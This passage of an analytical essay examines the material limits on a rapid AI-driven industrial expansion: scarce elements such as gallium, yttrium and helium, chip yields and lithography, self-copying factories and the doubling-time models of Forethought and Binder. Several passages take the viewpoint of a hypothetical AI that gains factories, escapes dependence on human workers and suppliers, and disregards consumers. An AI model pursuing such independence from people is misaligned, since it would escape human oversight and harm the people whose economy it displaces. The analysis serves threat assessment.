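China also refines over 90 per cent of the rare earths, a group of 17 metals. In October 2025 it announced controls that covered even foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, then suspended the controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. Licensing rules from April 2025 for seven other rare earths still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

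Yttrium, one of the seven, is about as common in rock as gallium, but it appears to be in serious shortage. In July, *中國稀土禁令發威！*, from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews (2026), reported a 150-fold gap between Chinese and overseas prices for yttrium oxide. In October, Japanese officials and trading executives warned that chip production could suffer within months, according to a Financial Times report relayed in EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

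Helium is in short supply because of a war. Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz has cut off most of that supply. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari plants and that Russia restricted its own exports. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). But by July 2026 the United States had become the leading helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). A chemist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any chip plant closing.

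Chip makers can probably outbid other users of helium. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together use 17 per cent of the helium, no more than balloons and airships do. Plants that extract neon from air could also collect helium as a fallback, but at today's neon output that would meet only about 0.1 per cent of helium demand.

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* describes AI as the newest of four sources of growth in copper demand. At 30 tonnes per megawatt, building 30 gigawatts of data centres in a year would take 900,000 tonnes, about 4 per cent of annual mine production. That is enough to raise prices but far from enough to stop construction. An AI that needed more copper quickly would do better to recover it from cities than from ordinary rock. Buildings, power lines and machines now contain perhaps 500 million tonnes of copper, equal to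 over 20 years of mining, and much of it is nearly pure.

### Replacing the scarce elements

Most of the scarce elements have substitutes, at a price in performance.

| Element | Possible replacement | What the chip maker or data centre loses |
|---|---|---|
| Copper in chips | Aluminium, the usual wiring until the late 1990s | Wires of the same size resist current about 1.6 times as much and fail sooner |
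| Copper in cables | Aluminium | Cables have to be thicker |
| Tungsten | Molybdenum or cobalt | Factories need new processes |
| Tantalum in capacitors | Aluminium, niobium or ceramics | Larger, less stable or dearer parts |
| Hafnium | Zirconium, or the silicon dioxide used before 2007 | Little with zirconium; much more leakage with silicon dioxide |
| Germanium in transistors | Silicon alone | Speed |
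| Gallium in power converters | Silicon | Some efficiency |
| Gallium in lasers | Indium phosphide, for some wavelengths | Indium is another by-product, mostly of zinc |
| Helium as an inert gas | Argon or nitrogen | Slower cooling |

Replacing an element is therefore usually an engineering project, and may take years even when the alternative is well known. Buyers can't wait that long, so prices can rise sharply even when substitutes exist. USGS's *Tantalum* (2026) describes the world's tantalum resources as adequate and lists many substitutes, but TrendForce's *Tantalum Prices Nearly Triple on AI Demand, Supply Disruptions* (2026) reports that the price of ingots rose from 2,600 yuan a kilogram at the end of 2025 to 6,650 by August. A few uses have no substitute. Goodin notes that only helium can cool things below about −256 °C.

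A different kind of computer might not need scarce elements, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts and is almost entirely carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, with some phosphorus and common salts. But the brain is slow, and nobody knows how to manufacture one. *Nanosystems* describes computers that work by sliding diamond-like rods. These would be mostly carbon, but building them would require molecular manufacturing.

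Carbon electronics is further along. In 2019 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 transistors in which carbon nanotubes carried the current. An H100, by comparison, has 80 billion transistors. The nanotubes replaced silicon, which is abundant, but the transistors still used platinum, titanium and hafnium oxide. Other alternatives to ordinary silicon chips often need rarer materials. Superconducting circuits typically use niobium and liquid helium, and one kind of experimental computing memory uses germanium, antimony and tellurium.

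### What limits the number of chips

Having all the right atoms gets a manufacturer surprisingly little. Suppose that flaws land at random on a wafer, with an average of *D* per square centimetre. The chance that a chip of area *A* has none is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

For a processor the size of the H100's, 0.1 flaws per square centimetre gives a yield of 44 per cent, or about 27 perfect processors from the 60 or so that fit on a wafer. At 0.5 flaws, the yield is under 2 per cent, or about one processor. Factories with these two flaw rates would use the same elements in the same amounts, but one would make about 27 times as many perfect processors. Nvidia switches on only 132 of the processor's 144 main blocks, so many flawed ones are still usable, but flaws remain expensive. Engineers reduce them by tracking down thousands of small causes over months or years, and much of what they learn is specific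 to one factory.

Chip production is also limited by its tools. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines. Inside each one, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, creating a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors polished almost to atomic smoothness. Each machine uses about 400 grams of tin a day. ASML sold about 50 machines in 2025, which together weighed about as much as the iron in the Eiffel Tower. The materials for more would be easy to get, but few suppliers can make the mirrors and lasers, and they are slow to expand.

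In 2025, the tightest limits on AI chip production were advanced packaging, which joins finished processors to memory with thousands of tiny connections, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's supply of each, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. New packaging and memory plants take years to build. The paper forecasts that processors will become a tighter limit as AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

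China's control of scarce materials has let it raise other countries' costs, but has not given it the best chips. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, refines most of the world's germanium and rare earths, and has more silicon than it could ever use. But the Dutch government has not let ASML sell it extreme ultraviolet machines, so its chip makers have had to build their most advanced chips with older tools. These tools need several exposures to draw patterns that a newer machine draws in one, which takes longer and lowers yield.

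An AI might be better placed than a country to learn chipmaking, because know-how is information. A capable AI could perhaps work out in weeks what takes engineers years, at least where it could learn from existing factory data instead of waiting three months for each batch of wafers. It would still have to get the tools built, and today's tools come from thousands of specialised suppliers, which is why designs for self-copying factories leave chips to outsiders more often than any other part. Until the AI had replaced those suppliers, a working chip factory and the people who run it would be far more useful to it than the atoms they are made of.

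## Factories that build copies of themselves

A factory that could make all its own parts would not depend on parts suppliers. Given enough energy and raw material, it could build a second factory like itself, and the two could then build two more. Since the 1950s, engineers and scientists have drawn up plans for such factories that use mines, furnaces and robots of ordinary size. An AI might expand this way if molecular manufacturing proved impossible or slow to arrive.

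### Closure

These plans depend on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-copying factory can supply. Von Neumann's kinematic model avoided the problem because its machine found finished parts floating nearby. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 summer study, divides closure into matter, energy and information. Matter closure consists of materials closure, which means the factory can get every element and chemical it uses from its surroundings, and parts closure, which means it can turn them into every component it contains. Energy closure means it can power this work, and information closure means it can direct the work without outside help.

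A factory can make every one of its parts and still fail if it makes some of them too slowly. A plant that produces one bearing a month and wears out two will eventually stop. A factory also needs tools, and according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar factories, full closure requires it to make every tool it uses to make its parts.

Those tools have parts of their own, which may need further tools, so the list could grow for ever. NASA's team worked out when it would end. Suppose that a design starts with *n* kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, *r* kinds that are not yet on the list. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

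$$n(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{n}{1-r}$$

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part, an *r* of 0.5 gives 2,000 in all, and an *r* of 0.9 gives 10,000. If *r* is 1 or more, the list never ends. In practice *r* should fall as the list gets longer, because a lathe that makes one shaft can make many others.

### What the last few per cent cost

Engineers who plan lunar factories usually measure closure by mass, because launch costs rise with every kilogram. Earlier studies that NASA's team reviewed had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent for some kinds of space manufacturing. Earth would send the rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts". If a factory's closure is *c*, the mass it must import each year is

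$$\text{imports} = (1-c)(G + W)$$

where *G* is the mass it adds by growing and *W* is the mass of worn-out equipment it replaces. The table follows a 100-tonne factory that doubles every year, leaving out wear.

| Closure by mass | Imports in the 10th year | Imports in the 20th year | Factory size at which imports reach 1,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,120 tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
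| 96% | 2,048 tonnes | 2.1 million tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 512 tonnes | 0.5 million tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |

At 96 per cent closure, a factory needs only one tonne of imports for every 25 tonnes it grows, but its imports double whenever it does. If it doubled every year and its suppliers could deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, exponential growth would end at 25,000 tonnes, and the factory would then add the same amount every year. Raising closure from 90 to 99 per cent would let it grow ten times as large before reaching that limit, but would delay the limit by only 3.3 years.

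Upkeep takes much less imported material than growth. If 5 per cent of a 100,000-tonne factory wore out each year, then at 99 per cent closure it would need 50 tonnes of imported replacements a year, compared with 1,000 tonnes of imports to double in size.

Mass is a poor guide to how much a factory depends on its suppliers. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, notes that a factory that makes 99 per cent of its mass locally can still depend completely on the last 1 per cent, such as electronics, seals and catalysts. Chips are usually the first thing designers choose to import, because making them takes many tonnes of equipment that produces only a few grams at a time. For a factory on Earth, the weight of those imports would hardly matter, and an AI would care much more about whether the supplier could refuse to sell.

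### From the seashore to the Moon

The mathematician Edward Moore described "artificial living plants" in *Scientific American* in 1956. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he recommended starting at the seashore. Air would provide nitrogen, oxygen and argon, seawater would provide hydrogen, chlorine, sodium, magnesium and sulphur, and the beach would provide silicon and possibly aluminium and iron. The machine would make wires, gears, pipes and tanks from these and assemble them into a copy of itself. Moore left engineers to work out how, but advised them to use as few materials as possible.

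NASA's team described a far more detailed design, in which a 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and spread into a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Five robots would melt soil into paving slabs while others dug. A chemical plant would extract elements, and two other sections would make parts and assemble them into machines. The seed would produce 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. In the study's growth table, a working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the lunar night.

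These figures were rough. The estimates for the seed's components add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, and its estimated power use ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. If its solar cells were 15 per cent efficient, the roof would generate an average of about 1.5 megawatts during the lunar day. That would bring the factory close to energy closure at the nominal figure, but at the top of the range it would need a roof nearly eight times as large.

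The design allowed about 3 tonnes for its own electronics plant, with importing chips as an alternative. That figure is hard to believe. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed. A lunar factory could use much cruder chips, but even the chip plants of 1980 filled whole buildings.

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-copying factory for deserts on Earth. *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article by Bass, describes a former missile range in New Mexico covered in solar panels, with suitcase-sized robots moving among them. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the robots would run on electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every ten square metres. Some would scrape up soil and take it to ovens as hot as 2,300 °C, where carbon would help separate the soil's ten most common elements.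 Others would make parts and panels. The colony would double every three to six months, and could eventually supply electricity, make fresh water or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Lackner and Wendt never listed the elements in the robots, tracks and ovens, so they did not show that the soil could supply every element needed. Freitas and Merkle also warned that hydrogen might leak from the ovens and explode in the air. They noted that other studies preferred acids, which work at much lower temperatures and leave fewer impurities.

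*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a 7.7-tonne set of equipment that cannot copy itself, instead of landing a complete factory. The set would include excavators, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three robots that people operate from Earth. It would use poor alloys to make a second generation of equipment 2.5 times as heavy as the first. Each later generation would use better materials and need fewer imports, until the sixth made everything locally.

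The electronics in the first set weigh about 390 kilograms, or 5 per cent of the total. In the fastest version of the plan, Earth lands 41 tonnes and the industry grows to 40,000 tonnes. If electronics stayed at 5 per cent of the mass and Earth supplied them all, it would have to send about 2,000 tonnes of them. Metzger and colleagues therefore concluded that the Moon would need its own chip-making machines within a few decades. They acknowledged that making nearly everything there is far easier than making everything, mainly because of chips.

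The spreadsheet model by Metzger and colleagues is sensitive to printing speed. Turyshev recalculated the annual output of the first set of machines with printers running at a fifth of the assumed speed, less sunlight, and a fifth of the parts failing inspection. It fell from 24.5 tonnes to 2.24. At the original rate, the first set could make its heavier successor in about nine months. At the lower rate it would take about eight years, and the machines might wear out before they finished. Metzger and colleagues had anticipated slow printing and suggested casting most of the parts in moulds instead.

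### What people have built

Nobody has built any of these factories. NASA's team proposed working towards one on Earth in four stages, which make it easier to see how far the real machines have got:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy does the same.
2. The robot also assembles other useful products.
3. It makes all the parts itself, including those of its tools, from metal bars, sheets and other feedstock.
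4. It makes the feedstock from ores and soil.

In 2002 a robot made of LEGO assembled a copy of itself from ready-made modules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in 1998, where large robots put together about 1,000 smaller ones a year from supplied parts. The plant's robots don't copy themselves, because the small robots don't build the large ones.

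RepRap 3D printers make about half of their own parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the project in 2005 to create a cheap printer that could print its own components. By 2008 a RepRap had printed a set of plastic parts for another one. People buy the motors, metal rods, circuit boards and plastic, and assemble the machine by hand. Bowyer compared this to the way flowers depend on insects, since people gain a useful machine by helping it to reproduce. The project shows that a machine that makes only some of its own parts can spread widely when people want copies of it and an existing industry sells the missing parts.

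Nobody has come close to making a machine that copies itself from soil. Designs for lunar factories continue to appear, such as *Design and Optimization of a Self-Expanding Lunar Factory* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton.

### From soil to solar cells

Seven elements make up 98 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains: oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminium, magnesium and titanium. In NASA's design, the factory would turn the soil into machines like this:

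1. An electric field sorts the soil into different minerals.
2. Hydrofluoric acid breaks the minerals down, and further reactions separate the elements.
3. Solar furnaces melt iron, aluminium and basalt, and robots cast them into parts, which lasers trim to size.
4. Lasers cut aluminium into wire, and a machine wraps the wire in spun basalt thread. This replaces both the copper and the plastic in an ordinary cable.
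5. Other equipment makes solar cells. Metzger and colleagues, who used thin films of silicon, allowed under 200 kilograms for a machine that does this.
6. Robots dump the leftover slag in the pit and pave over it as the factory expands.

Molten silica also gives glass. The acid is harder to replace because a tonne of the soil contains only 174 grams of fluorine. The factory would therefore have to recover nearly all the acid it used.

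How much soil the factory has to process depends on its scarcest ingredient. If element *n* makes up a fraction *O<sub>n</sub>* of the finished machines and *I<sub>n</sub>* of the soil, and the plant recovers a fraction *E<sub>n</sub>* of it, then each kilogram of machine needs

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

kilograms of soil. NASA's team assumed 93 per cent recovery. A machine that is half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram to supply the iron. If it were also 1 per cent copper, the copper would take about 750 kilograms. The factory can extract everything from the same soil, so the largest figure decides how much it has to dig.

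| What the product is made of | Number of elements | Soil for each kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average mix of non-fuel materials used in the US, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Full mix of materials used by US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90 per cent of the product's mass. Nearly all the other digging would be for the last few per cent. The lunar factory does so much better than American industry because its designers left out most of the elements, but about 98 per cent of the soil it processed would still end up as waste or landfill. Metzger and colleagues' first set is less wasteful because it imports its electronics, but it still digs 20 kilograms of soil an hour to make 4 kilograms of parts.

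A factory that needs a rare element can process more soil, redesign its machines or find a richer source. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) favours machines made from common minerals, with asteroids supplying some of the missing elements. On Earth, the richer source is ore. With copper ore of 0.7 per cent and 80 per cent recovery, the machine that needed 750 kilograms of lunar soil for its copper would need less than 2 kilograms of ore. The factory would then depend on a few mines and on transport from them, and would make little use of ordinary rock.

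### The economy as a self-copying factory

The world economy already has full closure. It takes in sunlight but no materials from beyond the Earth, and people built all its mines, power stations and chip plants using earlier machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites the factories of the United States as proof that full closure is possible. That example is weaker now, because American chip makers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The book also mentions Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned iron ore, coal and rubber into finished cars. To copy itself, the complex would also have had to make blast furnaces, rolling mills and presses.

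The economy copies itself as a network in which no single site makes everything. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" for this reason. They expected industry in space to grow in the same way, with one laboratory supplying chips to many other sites. The network can make its own machines from the ores, fuels, water and air it uses now, but it might not be able to make them from granite alone.

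People are part of this network, and they reproduce without being manufactured. Some critics have therefore denied that the economy proves anything about machines, because the machines would soon stop if the workers died out. Freitas and Merkle replied that medicine might end ageing, so that the same people could run industry for ever. They also argued that a system that makes all its own structure counts as self-copying even if people control it. Freitas and Zachary (1981) had already suggested that people could live in the lunar factory and help it to reproduce. Counting such systems as self-copying is reasonable, but it doesn't help an AI that wants to do without people, because its factories would have to make the workers too.

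Replacing workers with robots would make closure harder in some ways. Industry would have to produce billions of extra motors, bearings, sensors and chips, which are among the parts that designers of lunar factories most want to import. Since robots don't heal as people mostly do, industry would also have to repair them.

In another way, closure would become easier, because much of today's industry exists to feed, house, clothe and transport people. An economy of machines could drop most of that and keep only the branches that make machines, energy and materials. The smallest such economy could weigh almost anything between 100 tonnes, NASA's guess for a complete factory, and roughly a trillion tonnes, the weight of everything people have built and not yet thrown away.

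Information closure would change the most. NASA's team estimated that a description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which a phone can now hold. But storing instructions is only a small part of running a factory. Workers notice when a machine sounds wrong, work around missing parts and know things that nobody has written down. An AI would have to learn this before it could run a factory without them.

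An AI on Earth could start inside an economy that is already closed, rather than with a 100-tonne seed, and replace human work one task at a time. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machines that leave for Mars, argues that dependence on resources under human control could decline in stages as closure rises. Turyshev's point about the last 1 per cent suggests that some dependence would remain until the final essential task was automated.

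Both can be right, because a stockpile can delay a shortage. Turyshev calculates that 20 units that each last 30 years on average need only eight spares for a 99 per cent chance of getting through five years without deliveries. A warehouse of chips could therefore keep a fixed number of machines working for years after chip production stopped, but a population of machines that doubled every year would soon use up the supply.

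## How fast automated industry could grow without nanotechnology

An AI that took over an industrial economy one task at a time would still have to wait for the economy to grow, and at present the world economy takes about 25 years to double. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that ordinary mines, factories and robots could do it in about a year. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The note describes three stages:

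1. AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them as they work. Physical output rises about tenfold.
2. Robots replace the workers, and factories can then build more factories without people. At first the robots double in number about once a year.
3. Industry builds smaller and faster machines until it reaches nanotechnology, and doubling takes days or weeks.

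The first two stages don't depend on the dispute over molecular assemblers.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that value took the form of new factories, the sector would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce its own worth. The real figure would be shorter, because the first new factories would start producing before the last were finished. With continuous reinvestment the doubling time is

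$$\ln 2 \times \frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

or 1.7 years if 8 per cent of the capital wears out annually. Davidson and Hadshar start from the two-year figure and expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which brings it down to a year or less.

However, the ratio leaves out manufacturers' suppliers. Value added excludes the steel, electricity and transport that a manufacturer buys, and the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power stations and railways that supply them. If manufacturing doubled, those mines, power stations and railways would have to double too.

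The other estimate is of how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reaches nearly the same answer by assuming a $50,000 salary, five times the hours and $25,000 a year in running costs. It also gives a slower example, in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years but spend a quarter of their capacity on other goods, so their number doubles about every two and a half years.

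The payback calculation uses today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same work, so it makes more sense as a count of labour. At $20 an hour, $100,000 buys 5,000 hours of work, which such a robot could supply in five months. But robots also need factories to build them. Davidson and Hadshar note that a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the owner would have to recover the cost in one. They lengthen the estimate to between one and two years to account for this and for the cost of building in a hurry. They then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's present cost pays for human thinking that AI would do for almost nothing. Their main text concludes that doubling would take about a year, while their appendix ends with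 "a few years".

### The whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), included the missing mines and power stations. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and asked how fast they could all grow together if machines did all the work. The condition is

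$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

where *x* lists the output of each industry, *Ax* is what production uses up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, *Bx* is the stock of equipment that the output requires, and *g* is the growth rate. Von Neumann, who also designed the universal constructor, showed how to find the largest possible *g*. For an economy with a single industry, it is value added divided by capital, minus wear, which is essentially Forethought's ratio.

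Binder then added complications one at a time. The table gives the months needed to double, calculated from his growth rates.

| Included in the model | Plants run as they do now | Wartime shifts | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Dearer mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
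| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption slows growth more than any other factor in the table. An AI that controlled the factories and cared little about consumers would expand industry at close to the rate in the fourth row.

Binder's model also casts doubt on Forethought's tenfold gain in the first stage. That figure multiplies a doubling from better workers by a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff moving to manual jobs. But a better crew won't get more steel out of a furnace already running at capacity. In Binder's model, putting every American plant on wartime shifts raises the growth rate by only about 40 per cent. Getting much more out of directed workers would require new equipment, which is subject to the same limits on building capital.

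An economy can't switch to maximum growth at once, because it must first change what it produces. In the fastest-growing economy in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent today, and construction makes up 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double at first and two years to double again.

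The economists Trammell and Korinek find that in models of economic growth, automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. The agreement is encouraging, but these writers all assume that machines can do every job. Chipmaking may be hard to automate, and readers of Binder's series suggested that chip plants would slow everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an economy needs and that building more plants can make up for long delays, but he granted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables. The tables show what a chip plant costs, but not how long people or machines would take to learn to run a new one.

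### Where the doublings end

Suppose an AI starts with automated mines, factories and power plants that together use one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, and doubles this industry every year. Humanity uses about 20,000 gigawatts, roughly a third of it in factories and mines.

| Level reached | Power (terawatts) | Years of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Today's factories and mines | 7 | 12.8 |
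| All human energy use today | 20 | 14.3 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 4 °C | 2,600 | 21.3 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 6,000 | 22.5 |
| 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth | 10,000 | 23.3 |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 | 27.4 |

The size of the starting stock matters less than one might expect. Automated industry would take 13 years to match world industry, but under seven if it started at 1 per cent of world industry, and ten years longer than the original 13 if it started with a single megawatt.

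The waste heat limit here is about a quarter of the one Freitas used for his replicators. His formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds, which traps more heat. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. On that basis, 4 °C of warming takes about 5 watts per square metre, or 2,600 terawatts over the whole Earth.

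This limit also applies to solar power on ordinary land. Panels reflect about 5 per cent of sunlight, whereas land reflects about 25 per cent on average. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, panels would therefore absorb about 40 watts per square metre more than the land would, which is about as much as good panels would deliver as electricity. Panels at sea would add much less heat, because water already absorbs most of the light.

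Land would become a source of conflict well before the last row of the table. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying today's 20 terawatts would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Five doublings later, the panels would need 16 million square kilometres, roughly as much land as all the world's crops. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could use 100 times as much energy by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts, but that works only if panels turn all of that sunlight into useful energy. At 40 watts per square metre, it would take an area equal to a third of the world's land.

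Davidson and Hadshar use the 5 per cent figure to work out how many robots the Earth could support. If each robot needed 100 watts, as a human body does, the Earth could support 100 trillion, or about 12,000 for every person. Even covering all the land with panels this good would not supply enough power for them.

### Would the doublings get shorter?

Many products become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This pattern is called a learning curve or experience curve. Solar panels have followed one for decades, with the price falling about 20 per cent per doubling. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots and factories become half as expensive to make, they can multiply twice as fast. If the cost halves after every *m* doublings of production, the doubling time τ shrinks as the stock *N* grows:

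$$\tau = \tau_0 \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-1/m}$$

The values of *m* come from other industries because no trustworthy data for robots was available. Studies give 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and 3 for the economy as a whole, though the last figure is based on research spending instead of units produced. The table below starts with a one-year doubling time and follows growth by a factor of 1,000, which is slightly more than today's factories and mines could grow before solar panels covered all the land.

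| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 7.2 years | 6 months |
| 5 | 5.4 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 3.9 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 9 hours |

Forethought's own calculation gives much shorter doubling times because it starts from the 100,000 or so humanoid robots ever built and assumes a billionfold increase. Doubling takes about nine hours with *m* at 3 and a thirtieth of a second with *m* at 1, which is absurd. Davidson and Hadshar don't take these results literally, but the starting point is a problem even for the more moderate ones. Humanoid robots are new, so their makers have most of the learning ahead of them. People have been smelting metal for thousands of years, so less learning remains there, and smelting capacity would have to grow along with the robots. The note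 concedes that any type of equipment with a worse learning curve could hold back the rest.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do it in about six weeks, so they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this kind of analogy weak evidence on its own and asks for engineering estimates instead. The analogy also leaves out the animals' food, as the plan for engineered insects did. A well-fed rat is like a factory that receives finished parts and electricity from outside. Animals also don't set a true upper limit, since engineers can outdo evolution.

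Epoch AI gives one example of the engineering work it wants, Binder's study of energy. A power system can't multiply faster than it can generate the energy needed to build another one. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this takes about 1.6 years for solar power built with present American methods. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, equipment more than a year old would be a tiny fraction of the total, so Binder designed a system that has to last only a year. The panels would be plastic films weighing 100 grams per square metre, pegged to the ground with steel staples. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would generate the energy needed to build another in about ten days. Including the factories that make it, it could double in about 16 days.

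Nobody has built this system, which relies on solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. It also covers only energy. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains, may limit the growth rate instead.

A more cautious route to faster growth uses methods that industry has already tried. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each tonne of steel, a trade-off that would be worthwhile if robots made labour cheap. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines such older methods with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and removes offices and other things that only human workers need. Its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Each saving is plausible on its own, but several rest on rough guesses, such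 as how flimsy a machine can be before it stops working.

### Mines that take years to build

A new mine often takes more than a decade from discovery to production, and a power station takes several years. Such delays don't prevent yearly doubling, but they do make it more expensive. If a mine takes three years to build, an economy that doubles every year has to start building it when the economy is an eighth of the size that the mine will eventually serve. Binder shows how a delay *L* between spending and production reduces the growth rate from *g*<sub>0</sub> to *g*:

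$$g = g_0 e^{-gL}$$

| Doubling time without delay | With a delay of 6 months | With a delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 25 days | 3 months | 7.5 months |

These figures apply the delay to everything the economy builds. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so delays to mines alone would reduce growth much less than shown. Delays to factories would have a far larger effect. The bottom row shows that long construction times would rule out the fastest growth. To double its industry every few weeks, an AI would need factories that can be built in days.

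Falling ore grades have little effect on growth in Binder's model. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment for each tonne, growth would slow from 79 to 77 per cent a year. But extracting copper from ordinary rock instead of ore would take far more than ten times as much energy. The copper already in use is about a tenth of the resources still in the ground, so if industry grew without changing its methods, it would exhaust them during the fourth doubling. Industry would have to switch to aluminium for most wiring long before it reached the limits set by sunlight or heat.

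Oil would run short sooner. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries at the costs expected in 2030 lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. That estimate assumes only four hours of storage, which he accepts isn't enough.

Permits and landowners could delay this by years. Binder argues that they could not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon outproduce those that didn't. That is a reasonable guess about competing governments, but an AI without land of its own would still need at least one of them to let it build.

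### The robots of 2026

This growth can't start with today's robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks, compared with 89 per cent on a simulated test of handling objects. Anthropic found that general AI models can't yet control a humanoid robot without a separate, specially trained control program.

Progress has been fast, though. The roboticist Benjie Holson drew up 15 everyday challenges, such as washing windows and spreading peanut butter, and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson then published a harder list that included making a bed and hammering a nail. Even the tasks he called long took no more than five minutes, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid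 robots won't catch up*, while assembling furniture or painting a room takes hours. Factory and mining jobs take whole shifts, so they are further off than the first list suggests.

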